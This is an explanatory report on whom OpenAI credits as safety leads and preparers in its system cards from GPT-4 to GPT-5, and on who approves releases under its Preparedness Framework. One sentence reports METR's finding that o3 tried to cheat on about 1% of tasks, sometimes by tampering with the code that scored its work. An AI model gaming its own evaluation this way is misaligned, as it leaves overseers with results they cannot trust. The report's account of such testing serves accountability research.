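# Who OpenAI credits as preparers and safety leads in its system cards, 2023 to 2025

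## How an OpenAI system card is prepared and approved

OpenAI publishes a system card with each major model. The card describes the model's risks, the tests that staff and outsiders ran on it, and the safeguards OpenAI added. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), for instance, covers a model that can hold a spoken conversation. It describes the model's training data, lists risks such as imitation of a user's voice, and explains OpenAI's safeguards and how well they worked in tests.

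Some cards end with credits, which group people by the work they did in some cards and list only names in others. The credits are useful evidence of who does safety work at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence of who approved a model's release, because OpenAI's rules assign testing and release decisions to different roles.

Several teams share the testing and the safeguards. Safety Systems works on the models' behaviour. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that Johannes Heidecke, who took over from Lilian Weng as head of Safety Systems in 2024, covered alignment (getting models to act as their makers intend) and the company's tests for severe risks. Preparedness builds and runs those tests. Policy Research advises on the risks of new models and on safeguards. The platform safety teams, as OpenAI (2025) called them in an update on its voluntary commitments, write the usage policies,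 watch how people use the products and act against abuse. The industry usually calls this work trust and safety. Superalignment studied how to safely build AI smarter than people, until OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, the month its two leaders left.

### From testing to publication

On 16 April 2025, OpenAI published the system card for o3 and o4-mini, two models it trained to reason at length before answering (OpenAI, 2025). The card shows the whole sequence from preparation to approval.

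The card begins with internal safety tests. Staff put harmful requests to the models and used an automated grader to check whether the answers broke OpenAI's policy. On the harder of two sets of requests, o3 stayed within policy 92% of the time, the same as the earlier model o1, and o4-mini did so 90% of the time. Other tests covered bias, invented facts and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. On questions about public figures, o3 invented facts at a rate of 33%, compared with 16% for o1. OpenAI reported this result and still released the model. This broke no rule because OpenAI's formal thresholds for release apply only to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

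Outsiders also test the models, often well before the final version exists. For GPT-4o, OpenAI recruited more than 100 red teamers, people who try to make a model behave harmfully. Ten of them started on an early version in March 2024, and by the fourth phase 65 were using the voice feature in the iPhone app. OpenAI then turned some of their findings into repeatable tests. For o3 and o4-mini, red teamers compared anonymised answers from several models and picked the least safe. Specialist organisations did longer studies. METR, a research nonprofit, had 15 days and found that o3 tried to cheat on about 1% of task attempts, in some cases by tampering with the code that scored its work. OpenAI wrote the summary of METR's report that appears in the card.

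An outsider's name in a system card shows only that they took part in testing. In the o1 card, OpenAI (2024) thanked its testers and added that taking part is "not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI".

OpenAI then runs the Preparedness tests, named after its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to measure severe risks and decide which safeguards a release needs. Under the version in force for o3, staff measure three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. They try to draw out the most a model can do, partly by testing variants that OpenAI has trained not to refuse requests. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology, for example, if it can give a novice with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

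Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee drawn from across the company. OpenAI wrote in the o3 card that SAG had reviewed the results and determined that neither model reached High in any of the three categories. The models therefore did not need a Safeguards Report, a second document that the policy requires once a model reaches High. The cybersecurity finding seems fairly clear, since neither model could break into a simulated company network without being given part of the solution. Biology was closer to the threshold, and OpenAI wrote that several tests showed its models "on the cusp" of giving novices the kind of help that would count as High. The policy requires SAG to weigh all the evidence rather than rely on a score alone, so SAG had to make a judgement close to the threshold, and OpenAI did not name any of the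 members who made it.

The last step is publication, and the published card does not always describe the exact model that the public gets. OpenAI ran o1's Preparedness tests and outside red teaming on a near-final version, and its internal safety tests on the version it released on 5 December 2024. Two weeks later it added a passage to the card explaining this, which included the sentence "We determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable" but did not identify who "we" were. OpenAI also does not always publish a card when it releases a product. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a newsletter report of April 2025, noted that OpenAI had released its deep research tool weeks before the card for it, and had just released GPT-4.1 without a card on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

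### Who recommends, who decides and who can overturn

OpenAI has published two versions of the framework that are relevant to cards up to GPT-5. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is dated 18 December 2023. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025, one day before the o3 card. The GPT-4 card of March 2023 predates both.

| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
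|---|---|---|
| Test for release | Risk of "medium" or lower after safeguards | At High, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| SAG's part | Assesses each case; its chair sends leadership a draft of next steps | Judges capabilities and safeguards; recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards |
| Final decision | CEO or the CEO's designee | CEO or the CEO's designee |
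| Power to reverse | Board | Board |
| Who appoints SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |

Both versions give the final decision to the CEO or a designee. In the beta, OpenAI made that person "the default decision-maker on all decisions". In Version 2, that person is responsible for "making all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks", and these decisions explicitly include the "go/no-go" on a release. Both versions state that SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", which means that leadership can act without waiting for it. SAG can find that a model's safeguards are inadequate and recommend against releasing it on the proposed terms, but it cannot veto the release.

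Version 2 leaves more to judgement than the beta did. Under the beta, SAG's rating came close to deciding whether a model could be released. SAG rated o1 medium overall, both before and after safeguards, and medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI allowed a release. Version 2 dropped the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in the work. A model rated High can now be released if first SAG and then the CEO judge its safeguards good enough. As worded, version 2 also no longer requires leadership, which receives SAG's advice, to consult the board when it picks SAG's members.

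Under both versions, the board acts as a check on that person and "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". Reuters reported this power in the headline of its article *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). But a release can go ahead without a board vote.

Since 2024 the board has done much of its oversight through a Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May of that year, its leaders included the CEO, Sam Altman, who would therefore help advise the board on his own company's safety decisions. He left the committee in September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, *Fortune*). OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists the new membership: Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair, with Adam D'Angelo, Paul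 Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. According to the same announcement, the committee and the full board have "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed", and both reviewed the safety assessment of o1. Version 2 defines the committee's own powers slightly more narrowly, in that the committee can review decisions and demand reports, but the board has the power to reverse decisions.

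*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI was still applying it in September, when *Path to Astra* placed a model at "Critical", the level above High, for the first time.

### What OpenAI has made public about SAG

The board committee's members are publicly known, but neither version of the framework lists the members of SAG. The best-documented member is Sandhini Agarwal. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, had chaired the group for two months. The spokesperson described her as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions on which safeguards a model needs.

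That would mean she became chair in about February 2025. She would then have been chair for the o3 review. She would probably also have been chair for GPT-5 in August, an inference from the rules that members serve one-year terms and leadership can reappoint them. Obsolete did not report who chaired SAG before her, when the group reviewed o1. It also wrongly described Version 2 as introducing SAG, which was already in the beta.

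The spokesperson gave Agarwal's name while explaining a reorganisation. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the head of Preparedness since July 2024, had left that post some weeks earlier. OpenAI had spread the team's work across several groups and put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". If that description is right, SAG had become more important in approving models just as OpenAI stopped having a publicly known head of Preparedness.

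### Why the credits do not show who approved a model

The role credits from GPT-4 to o3-mini have no heading for a "preparer" or an "approver". Some have headings with "Leadership" in them, which cover people who led some part of the work on a model. Those people may have had no say over its release. In the framework, "OpenAI Leadership" means one decision-maker, the CEO or whoever the CEO designates, who need not appear in the credits. For GPT-4, the heading cannot refer to a decision under the framework, which did not yet exist.

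OpenAI probably has an internal record of the decision. In Version 2, it committed to documenting the reports that go to SAG, along with the group's decisions and reasoning, and to letting employees request a summary. It also promised to publish the scope of testing, the results in each category and its reasoning for the release, with redactions where it sees a need, but it did not promise to publish names.

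There has been surprisingly little direct argument about whether one named team should be responsible for judging catastrophic risk. The closest to a debate is The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which followed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness in July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders in each risk area reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The article's case for a single team is accountability, since regulators, reporters and the company's own staff would know afterwards who made the decision. Its case for spreading the work is that a central team may file warnings and forget them, while specialists who sit with the engineers are close enough to the models to act.

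Both arguments are about teams, and neither extends to naming individuals in a system card. A former employee gave the first some support, telling Obsolete, in a comment about the company's safety procedures, "I could never really tell what we had promised", or who was working on it. If staff could not tell, readers of a card are unlikely to. On the other side, OpenAI has written that making its models safe takes "the work of many teams across the organization". That is surely true of the testing, but it is a poor reason for leaving out the approver, because the company's policy gives one person the final decision.

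The policy also limits what a name would add, because it already makes the CEO responsible for a release, directly or through a designee. Outsiders cannot learn from the o3 card's account of the SAG review whether Altman made the decision himself, whether anyone on SAG disagreed about biology, or what the group advised about the release beyond its finding on the thresholds. Readers would learn more from these details, which OpenAI could publish in a few lines, than from a full list of SAG's members.

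## The safety staff named by role, from GPT-4 to o3-mini

OpenAI has disclosed much more about who did the safety work on its models than about who accepted the results. Between March 2023 and January 2025, it published role credits for five models: GPT-4, GPT-4V, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. Several people, including Sandhini Agarwal, appear in all five sets of credits, so readers can follow people and their titles from model to model. Names within each group are in roughly alphabetical order, so their order doesn't indicate rank.

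### GPT-4 and GPT-4V

OpenAI published the credits for GPT-4 in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* by Achiam, Adler and colleagues, released with the model in March 2023. Safety titles are spread across the parts on training, evaluation and deployment.

The training part credits Jan Leike and Ryan Lowe each as "Alignment co-lead". It credits Johannes Heidecke and Chong Zhang each as "Refusals & model safety co-lead", a role that includes training a model to refuse harmful requests.

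The evaluation part lists the people closest to the system card. Agarwal and Gretchen Krueger co-led the card, and Lama Ahmad was "Expert red teaming & adversarial testing program lead". Tyna Eloundou and Kai Xiao co-led safety evaluations. Michael Lampe led tests on privacy and personal data, and Pamela Mishkin led tests on economic impact and overreliance (people trusting the model too much).

The deployment part lists Agarwal again, as "Launch safety lead", and Dave Willner as "Trust & safety lead". Kim Malfacini was "Usage policy lead", Andrea Vallone "Detection & refusals policy lead" and Derek Chen "Monitoring & response lead".

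That makes fifteen people with lead titles in safety, policy or alignment, on a fairly broad count. Nobody's title puts them in charge of safety for the whole model. Agarwal comes closest, as the only person with two lead titles, one for the card and one for the launch.

Forty-two people appear below the leads, under "System card & broader impacts analysis". They include all fifteen leads except Leike. The group also includes Miles Brundage, Daniel Kokotajlo and Richard Ngo, who had no lead title, and people whose titles had little to do with safety, such as Bianca Martin, who managed the release programme. The heading covers both writing the card and studying the model's effects on society, such as changes to jobs or the spread of disinformation, so the list doesn't show who drafted text, ran tests or commented on a draft. Forty-two is therefore a poor estimate of the size of OpenAI's safety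 staff in early 2023, though it is better evidence of how widely the company drew on its staff for the card.

Six months later OpenAI released GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. OpenAI published the credits in a separate document, *GPT-4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), which for the first time gives safety its own section. The section's leads are Agarwal for policy research, Ahmad for red teaming and Zhang for "Safety systems research". Ahmad also appears with Rosie Campbell and Ashyana-Jasmine Kachra under "Red teaming leaders". Twelve people are listed under safety systems research and six, including Brundage, under policy research. The deployment section names Madelaine Boyd as "Trust & safety engineering lead".

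OpenAI seems to have put these credits together fairly informally. Raul Puri, who led the project's research engineering, assembled them, and Boyd's first name is spelled three ways. Puri is listed in the safety systems research group and in many of the engineering groups, so a name under a safety heading does not necessarily mean that safety was the person's main job.

### GPT-4o

By the time of the GPT-4o card, in August 2024, OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework, and the credits have a matching title. Under the heading "Preparedness, Safety, Policy", OpenAI named four leads:

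- Johannes Heidecke, "Safety lead"
- Saachi Jain, "Audio safety lead"
- Tejal Patwardhan, "Preparedness lead"
- Troy Peterson, "Red-teaming lead"

Jain's title reflects what was new about the model, its use of speech, which is the subject of much of the card. Policy is in the heading, but there is no policy lead. Agarwal and Ahmad, who had led policy research and red teaming for GPT-4V, are among the 42 "Core contributors" without a title. (That this group is as large as the GPT-4 one is a coincidence.)

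The same credits separately list 55 people under "System Card Contributions". Only 23 of them also appear under "Preparedness, Safety, Policy". Others came from elsewhere in the company. Fred von Lohmann, for example, is also listed under "Legal", and Lindsay McCallum under "Communications + Marketing". Patwardhan, Jain and Peterson are on the list, but Heidecke, the safety lead for the model, is not. The list probably records who wrote, checked or supplied material for the document, and OpenAI probably treated leading the safety work as a separate contribution, so his absence doesn't show that he had no part in the card.

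The GPT-4 credits put everyone from the card's writers to people who studied the model's social effects under a single heading. The GPT-4o credits list safety work separately from work on the document, which makes the card's preparers easier to find, although neither list shows who ran a particular test.

### o1

OpenAI published two versions of the o1 card. The first, dated 12 September 2024, covers o1-preview and o1-mini. In it, OpenAI thanked 63 people "for their contributions" without giving their roles. The list includes Heidecke, Patwardhan and Agarwal, as well as von Lohmann and researchers who built the model, but the card doesn't show who led safety on OpenAI's first reasoning models.

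The 5 December system card, for the full o1, has the most detailed safety credits of the five. OpenAI listed 60 people under "Reasoning Technical Safety" and divided them into seven groups. Eight are "o1 Safety Leads": Agarwal, Jain, Patwardhan and Xiao, who had held lead titles for earlier models, and Boaz Barak, Sam Toizer, Eric Wallace and Jieqi Yu. Eleven people are in safety research and fourteen in safety infrastructure. Another fourteen are in "Preparedness Evaluations", including Evan Mays, Kevin Liu, Olivia Watkins and Neil Chowdhury. Ahmad, Lampe and Peterson make up "External Red Teaming", and four others did internal red teaming.

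The last group, "Safety Leadership", has six names: Alex Beutel, Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Johannes Heidecke, Lilian Weng and Mia Glaese. None of them is among the eight safety leads. The credits do not define either term, but the six include the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness and their predecessors. "Safety Leadership" therefore probably means senior managers, and "Safety Leads" means the people who directed the work on o1.

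The December card also has a longer version of the September thank-you list, with 74 names. Its purpose is narrower, since OpenAI thanked these people for contributions "to the System Card". As with GPT-4o, a person could work on the model's safety without being on this list. Boyd, for instance, is credited under safety infrastructure but is not among the 74.

OpenAI's web page of o1 credits has the same seven groups but lists 70 safety staff instead of 60. The ten additional people are Alec Helyar, Karan Singhal and Rahul Arora in safety research; Grace Zhao, Santiago Hernandez and Young Cha in safety infrastructure; Andy Applebaum, Elizabeth Proehl and Leyton Ho in "Preparedness Evaluations"; and Irina Kofman in "Safety Leadership". The page has no date, but it is probably the later and more complete list, because it also has extra names in the research groups and because seven of the ten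 people appear in the safety and preparedness groups for o3-mini.

### o3-mini

The credits for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, are much plainer. In the card of 31 January 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed 20 people under "Safety", 13 under "Frontier Evals and Preparedness" and the same three as before under "External Red Teaming", without naming a lead for any of these groups.

Most of the people with titles in December are still listed. Agarwal, Jain, Toizer, Wallace and Yu are under "Safety", and Patwardhan is with the Preparedness evaluators. Barak and Xiao do not appear. Quiñonero Candela, then head of Preparedness, is also under "Safety", between Yu and Boyd, and is not marked as a manager.

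Heidecke is the exception, as one of ten people listed under a general "Leadership" heading, including Sam Altman, the CEO, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. He is the only one of the ten who ran a safety team, though Dane Stuckey, also listed, worked on security. The heading covers the whole model, so his listing isn't evidence that he approved the release. OpenAI's rules reserve that decision for the CEO or a designee.

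### From policy to preparedness

Across the five sets, titles for preparedness and technical safety replace titles for policy and social effects. For GPT-4, OpenAI named leads for usage policy, refusals policy and economic impact. For GPT-4V, it named a "Policy research lead". No lead title in the later sets includes the word "policy", and no safety heading includes it after GPT-4o. "Broader impacts" appears in only one heading, for GPT-4.

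Part of this is a change of label. Agarwal was "Policy research lead" for GPT-4V and "o1 Safety Lead" fifteen months later. Vallone had a policy title for GPT-4 but is listed under "Safety Research" for o1. Both may have done much the same work throughout.

Another part of the difference is that the GPT-4 credits cover a whole product launch, including the API and the rules for customers. By 2025 OpenAI could release a model like o3-mini into products that already had usage policies, so it may not have needed anyone to lead on writing them.

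The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI adopted between GPT-4V and GPT-4o, also created work that had not existed in the same form before, so the titles probably changed to reflect it.

I don't think relabelling explains everything, though.

The content of the cards also changed. The GPT-4o card has a section on societal impacts, including emotional reliance on the model, health and scientific research. The o3-mini card has no such section. Apart from results on bias and multilingual performance, it is almost entirely about harmful requests, jailbreaks and severe risks. The credits are good evidence that OpenAI stopped presenting policy and social research as a distinct part of preparing a card, but only weak evidence that it did less of this work, which uncredited teams could have continued.

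### Card titles and job titles

A title in the credits applies to one model, and some match the holder's job much better than others. Willner's credit, "Trust & safety lead", is the closest match because it is nearly the same as his job title, head of trust and safety. TheWrap's *OpenAI's Head of Trust and Safety Steps Down for Advisory Role* identifies him by that title, and Stanford's biographical page *Dave Willner* describes him as the first person to hold the job.

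Heidecke's title changed from card to card, but his job probably did not. He was credited as "Safety lead" for GPT-4o, under "Safety Leadership" for o1 and under "Leadership" for o3-mini. The Singapore Conference on AI's contributor page *Johannes Heidecke* (April 2025) lists him as Head of Safety Systems, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) puts his time in that post at two years. He had therefore probably started by about the time of the GPT-4o card.

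The credits are most likely to mislead readers about Preparedness. Patwardhan was "Preparedness lead" for GPT-4o, but she did not head the Preparedness team. Mądry headed it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Altman said that Quiñonero Candela and Weng would take over the team (Reuters, 2024). Obsolete, citing The Information, reported that Patwardhan began to manage its daily operations.

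The GPT-4o card came out about two weeks after Altman's statement, and its credits list all four people in different places. Mądry and Weng are both under "Additional Leadership", and Weng is also listed as a core contributor to safety. Quiñonero Candela appears only under "System Card Contributions". Mądry was still head of Preparedness throughout the outside red teaming, which ran from March to late June. The "Preparedness lead" credit doesn't identify the head of the team, because neither the old head nor the new one is listed under it.

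Mądry's place in the o1 credits is harder to interpret, because he appears under "Safety Leadership" five months after leaving the Preparedness post. OpenAI may have been crediting him for work he did before the move, or he may have kept some responsibility for safety in his new job working on the kind of reasoning o1 was built to do.

Kofman's case is similar. Fortune (2024) reported in August that OpenAI had hired her from Meta to head strategic initiatives, which does not sound like a safety job, yet she is listed under "Safety Leadership" on the o1 web page and under "Safety" for o3-mini. Agarwal has no title in the o3-mini card, although she became chair of the Safety Advisory Group at about that time.

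### Outside testers

OpenAI also names 41 outside testers for GPT-4 and 25 for GPT-4V. The GPT-4o card names 97 people, slightly fewer than the "more than 100" red teamers it describes. It also names three organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Virtue AI. The red teamers spoke 45 languages between them and came from 29 countries. Their fields ranged from chemistry and cybersecurity to child safety and law, but the credits do not list each person's field.

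The September o1 card lists five individual testers and five organisations, while the December card lists 45 individuals and six organisations. The o3-mini card lists 31 individuals and one organisation, Gray Swan AI, which ran a public contest to jailbreak a near-final version of the model. OpenAI evidently goes back to testers it knows, since about 19 of the 31 individuals, allowing for variant spellings, had already been listed for GPT-4o or o1.

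From o1 onwards, the system cards also list "Preparedness Collaborators", with 14 names in September, 17 in December and 15 for o3-mini. It is unclear how many were outsiders. Steven Adler and Rosie Campbell appear on both o1 lists, and OpenAI had earlier credited them as staff.

OpenAI's list of testers in the o1 card comes with a disclaimer that taking part is not an endorsement, and some version of it appears in all of these cards and credits. Without it, readers could mistake a long list of independent experts for a list of supporters. The names also don't show how much access a tester had. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their users, tested o1 without access to the model's private reasoning and had to ask the model for summaries instead.

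### Titles and holders

The table gives the safety titles in each set of credits, with the size of a group where OpenAI named no lead.

| Card | Date | Safety titles and holders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | System card co-leads: Sandhini Agarwal, Gretchen Krueger. Launch safety: Agarwal. Red teaming: Lama Ahmad. Safety evaluations: Tyna Eloundou, Kai Xiao. Privacy evaluations: Michael Lampe. Economic impact and overreliance: Pamela Mishkin. Refusals and model safety: Johannes Heidecke, Chong Zhang. Alignment: Jan Leike, Ryan Lowe. Trust and safety: Dave Willner. Usage policy: Kim Malfacini. Detection and refusals policy: Andrea Vallone. Monitoring and response: Derek Chen |
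| GPT-4V | September 2023 | Policy research: Agarwal. Red teaming: Ahmad. Safety systems research: Zhang. Trust and safety engineering: Madelaine Boyd |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Safety: Heidecke. Audio safety: Saachi Jain. Preparedness: Tejal Patwardhan. Red teaming: Troy Peterson |
| o1, first version | September 2024 | No titles; one list of 63 names |
| o1, second version | December 2024 | o1 Safety Leads: Boaz Barak, Eric Wallace, Jieqi Yu, Xiao, Jain, Sam Toizer, Agarwal, Patwardhan. Safety Leadership: Alex Beutel, Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Heidecke, Lilian Weng, Mia Glaese (the web page adds Irina Kofman) |
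| o3-mini | January 2025 | No safety leads; Safety (20 people), Frontier Evals and Preparedness (13), External Red Teaming (3). Heidecke under general "Leadership" |

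## How the 2025 cards name people, from deep research to GPT-5

After o3-mini, OpenAI published role credits for one more model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025. For later releases, through GPT-5 in August, it either published names without roles or credited no staff in the card. The names for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 are on the web pages that announced the models rather than in the cards.

| Card | Date (2025) | Credit for OpenAI staff | Where the names are |
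|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | 25 February | No names | The card lists outside testers only |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February | Role credits, with no safety lead | Card and launch page |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April | Author list, nearly 400 names | Launch page |
| ChatGPT agent | July | No names | None in the card's web version |
| gpt-oss | 5 August | Author list, 124 names | Card |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | Author list, about 480 names | Launch page |

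### Deep research and GPT-4.5

The two February cards came out two days apart, but their credits have almost nothing in common.

Deep research, which is built on an early version of o3, searches the web and writes reports. The acknowledgments in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) list only 33 outside red teamers and one organisation, Lysios LLC, without the usual disclaimer that taking part is not an endorsement. Readers also can't tell which tester made which finding. For example, one red teamer used the tool to find the social media channels of a group with a history of promoting violence, but OpenAI did not say which one, though the tester may well have preferred that.

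OpenAI named no staff who ran or checked the tests behind deep research's cybersecurity rating, which is a bigger gap. The Safety Advisory Group rated the model medium risk, a level no earlier model had reached in that category. Less than a month before, OpenAI had named 13 people under "Frontier Evals and Preparedness" for o3-mini.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* has a full page of credits, with headings for research, scaling, "Safety Systems", deployment and "Executive Leadership". Safety Systems has 31 names, including Sandhini Agarwal, Lama Ahmad, Tejal Patwardhan, Sam Toizer and Eric Wallace. The research and scaling groups separate "core contributors" from other contributors, but the safety group does not, and it names no leads. The safety group also combines people whom OpenAI had listed separately for o3-mini as safety staff, Preparedness evaluators and red-teaming staff. Johannes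 Heidecke is one of 17 people under "Executive Leadership", along with Mia Glaese and Sam Altman.

"Safety Systems" is also the name of the team Heidecke ran, so the heading may only indicate which team people worked on at OpenAI, not what they did on GPT-4.5.

The launch page, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), has the same headings but 33 safety names. The two extra people are Andy Applebaum and Samuel Miserendino. The card reports GPT-4.5's results on SWE-Lancer, a test that gives models real freelance programming jobs, but its credits omit Miserendino, the test's first-named author. Under Safety Systems, the launch page also has "Grace Zhao", the spelling in the o1 credits, where the card has "Grace Zhou". As with o1, the web page is probably the more accurate list.

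Elsewhere in the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI did connect a named person to particular tests. Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote the questions for two tests of nuclear and radiological knowledge, one with 222 multiple-choice questions and the other with 87. OpenAI listed his fellowship and his doctorate in nuclear engineering, so readers can judge whether he was qualified to write the questions. The credits give no comparable information about the staff.

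### From o3 to GPT-5

The o3 and o4-mini card has no credits section. OpenAI (2025) instead listed contributors on the page announcing the models, alphabetically by first name and without headings. Heidecke, Agarwal, Ahmad and Patwardhan appear among the engineers and product staff. Ally Bennett is listed twice, so OpenAI may not have checked the list very closely.

The o3 card names organisations but does not list individual outside testers either. The organisations include METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs (which tested cybersecurity), and the US and UK governments' AI institutes. Red teamers spent about a thousand hours on biological risk and flagged 309 unsafe conversations, which OpenAI used to test its monitoring system. OpenAI had named and thanked people who did this kind of work for deep research.

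ChatGPT agent, released in July, can operate websites and carry out tasks for users. The web version of its card, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, ends with a conclusion and references. The card matters more for accountability than most of the others because OpenAI treated the model as High in biology, so its release depended on a judgement about its safeguards. OpenAI wrote of the risk that users would find new ways round the safeguards, "We believe this risk to be sufficiently minimized". Readers know from OpenAI's rules which roles make that judgement, but they cannot find out who prepared the evidence.

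Sixteen red teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety tried to defeat the safeguards. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours on the same problem and found three partial weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked across many requests, and OpenAI reported that it had patched all seven. In its account of this testing, OpenAI named the institutions but described the sixteen individuals only by their qualifications.

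The two gpt-oss models, released in August, are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists its contributors at the end, alphabetically by surname, with Altman between Jason Ai and Andy Applebaum. The list gives no roles, and OpenAI did not explain why. OpenAI said it called the document a model card because other people would build systems around the models and make their own safety decisions.

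GPT-5 followed two days later. The web page for its card lists only OpenAI as the author. The individual names are on the launch page, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), again in order of first name and without roles. Catalogues also index a version of the card dated 19 December 2025 under individual authors, which can make it look more like an ordinary research paper, where the first author has usually done the most work. OpenAI orders its lists by first name, so the launch pages for both o3 and GPT-5 begin with Aaditya Singh, and OpenAI's own reference to the GPT-4o card begins with "A. Hurst".

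OpenAI published these lists without saying why it had dropped roles. The GPT-4.5 credits group more than 300 names under headings, so length alone does not explain the change. The card for o3, which is a model rather than a product built on one, also has no staff credits, so OpenAI did not stop crediting staff only for products.

### Which earlier safety leads are on the lists

The unlabelled lists still show whether people who led safety work on earlier models contributed to later ones. The GPT-5 list includes all four people with lead titles for GPT-4o: Heidecke, Saachi Jain, Patwardhan and Troy Peterson. It also includes eight of the fifteen people with lead titles in safety, policy or alignment for GPT-4: Agarwal, Ahmad, Derek Chen, Heidecke, Michael Lampe, Pamela Mishkin, Andrea Vallone and Kai Xiao.

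The eight "o1 Safety Leads" of December 2024 were the last people OpenAI gave a safety lead title in these cards.

| o1 Safety Lead | GPT-4.5 | o3 and o4-mini | gpt-oss | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandhini Agarwal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boaz Barak | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saachi Jain | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tejal Patwardhan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sam Toizer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
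| Eric Wallace | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kai Xiao | No | No | No | Yes |
| Jieqi Yu | No | No | No | No |

Seven of the eight contributed to GPT-5, which is decent evidence of continuity among senior safety staff but doesn't show that they led that work. Missing names are harder to interpret. Xiao is missing from three lists but appears on the fourth, so an absence may mean only that someone was working on something else.

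Several of the managers listed under "Safety Leadership" for o1 are also on the GPT-5 list: Alex Beutel, Aleksander Mądry, Heidecke, Glaese and Irina Kofman. Two others from the o1 list, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, are not.

### What readers lose without roles

Above all, readers can no longer tell who led the safety work. Patwardhan, for example, was credited as "Preparedness lead" for GPT-4o, one of eight safety leads for o1, one of 13 evaluators for o3-mini, one of 31 people in Safety Systems for GPT-4.5, and one of about 480 contributors for GPT-5. These credits don't show whether her responsibilities grew or shrank over this period.

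Mądry's listing is even less informative. He had moved from Preparedness to research, so his work on GPT-5 could have been in either or both. For o1, OpenAI had at least listed him under a safety heading.

Readers also can't count the safety staff from the GPT-5 list, even roughly. OpenAI listed 60 safety staff in the December o1 card, 36 for o3-mini across three groups, and 31 in the GPT-4.5 card, though these counts are rough because the headings changed from card to card. One way to estimate the number for GPT-5 is to look for people from earlier safety groups. Of the 33 people on the GPT-4.5 launch page's Safety Systems list, 26 are on the GPT-5 list. But this method misses anyone who joined the safety teams after February 2025 and includes anyone who had since moved to other work, so the actual number could be higher or lower than 26.

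The third loss is information about who made particular decisions. An appendix to the gpt-oss card describes the advice OpenAI received on how to test whether an attacker could retrain the model to be dangerous. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, from the thresholds for biological risk, on the grounds that it covers real-world troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because it "provided a unique safety signal". The appendix includes the recommendation, the decision and the reason, which is more than most of the cards offer about a disagreement over method, but it doesn't identify who made the decision. The list of 124 contributors a few lines later doesn't help, because it includes communications staff and executives as well as safety researchers.

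These losses may be smaller than they seem, because the earlier titles could mislead, as "Preparedness lead" did, and even the most detailed role credits didn't show who ran each test. An author list also credits people whose work fits no heading, and it is less likely to make one person look solely responsible for the work of dozens. Still, even a misleading title gave readers a name to ask about, and OpenAI could have kept the headings and added a note explaining them.

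### Names in the references

The references at the end of the cards partly make up for the missing roles, because OpenAI staff designed many of the tests and published papers about them. In the o3 card, OpenAI cites the SWE-Lancer paper by Miserendino, Wang, Patwardhan and Heidecke. It also cites a paper on PaperBench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce published AI research. That paper has 13 authors, including Heidecke, Glaese and Patwardhan. Jain, Barak and Wallace helped write another cited paper, on deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used to train o3 to reason about its safety policies.

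For some tests, readers can learn more from the references than from the old credits, which seldom connected a person to a specific piece of work. But a paper's authors designed the test or method, in some cases more than a year before the model came out, and other staff may have run the test on o3 and interpreted the result. For tests without a published paper, readers have no author list to consult. OpenAI built some of its tests from private material, such as its own job interview questions and internal code.

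The references can also omit names. In the web version of the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI shortened the longer author lists to six names followed by "et al." PaperBench lists Heidecke, Glaese and Patwardhan as its last three authors, so the shortened entry omits them.

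## What happens in the credits when people leave

A name in OpenAI's credits is good evidence that someone worked on the model, but it doesn't show that they were still at the company when the card came out. OpenAI has credited several people after they left, marked a few with an asterisk and dropped others. Some names also disappeared from the credits and later returned, so a missing name is an even less reliable sign that someone had left.

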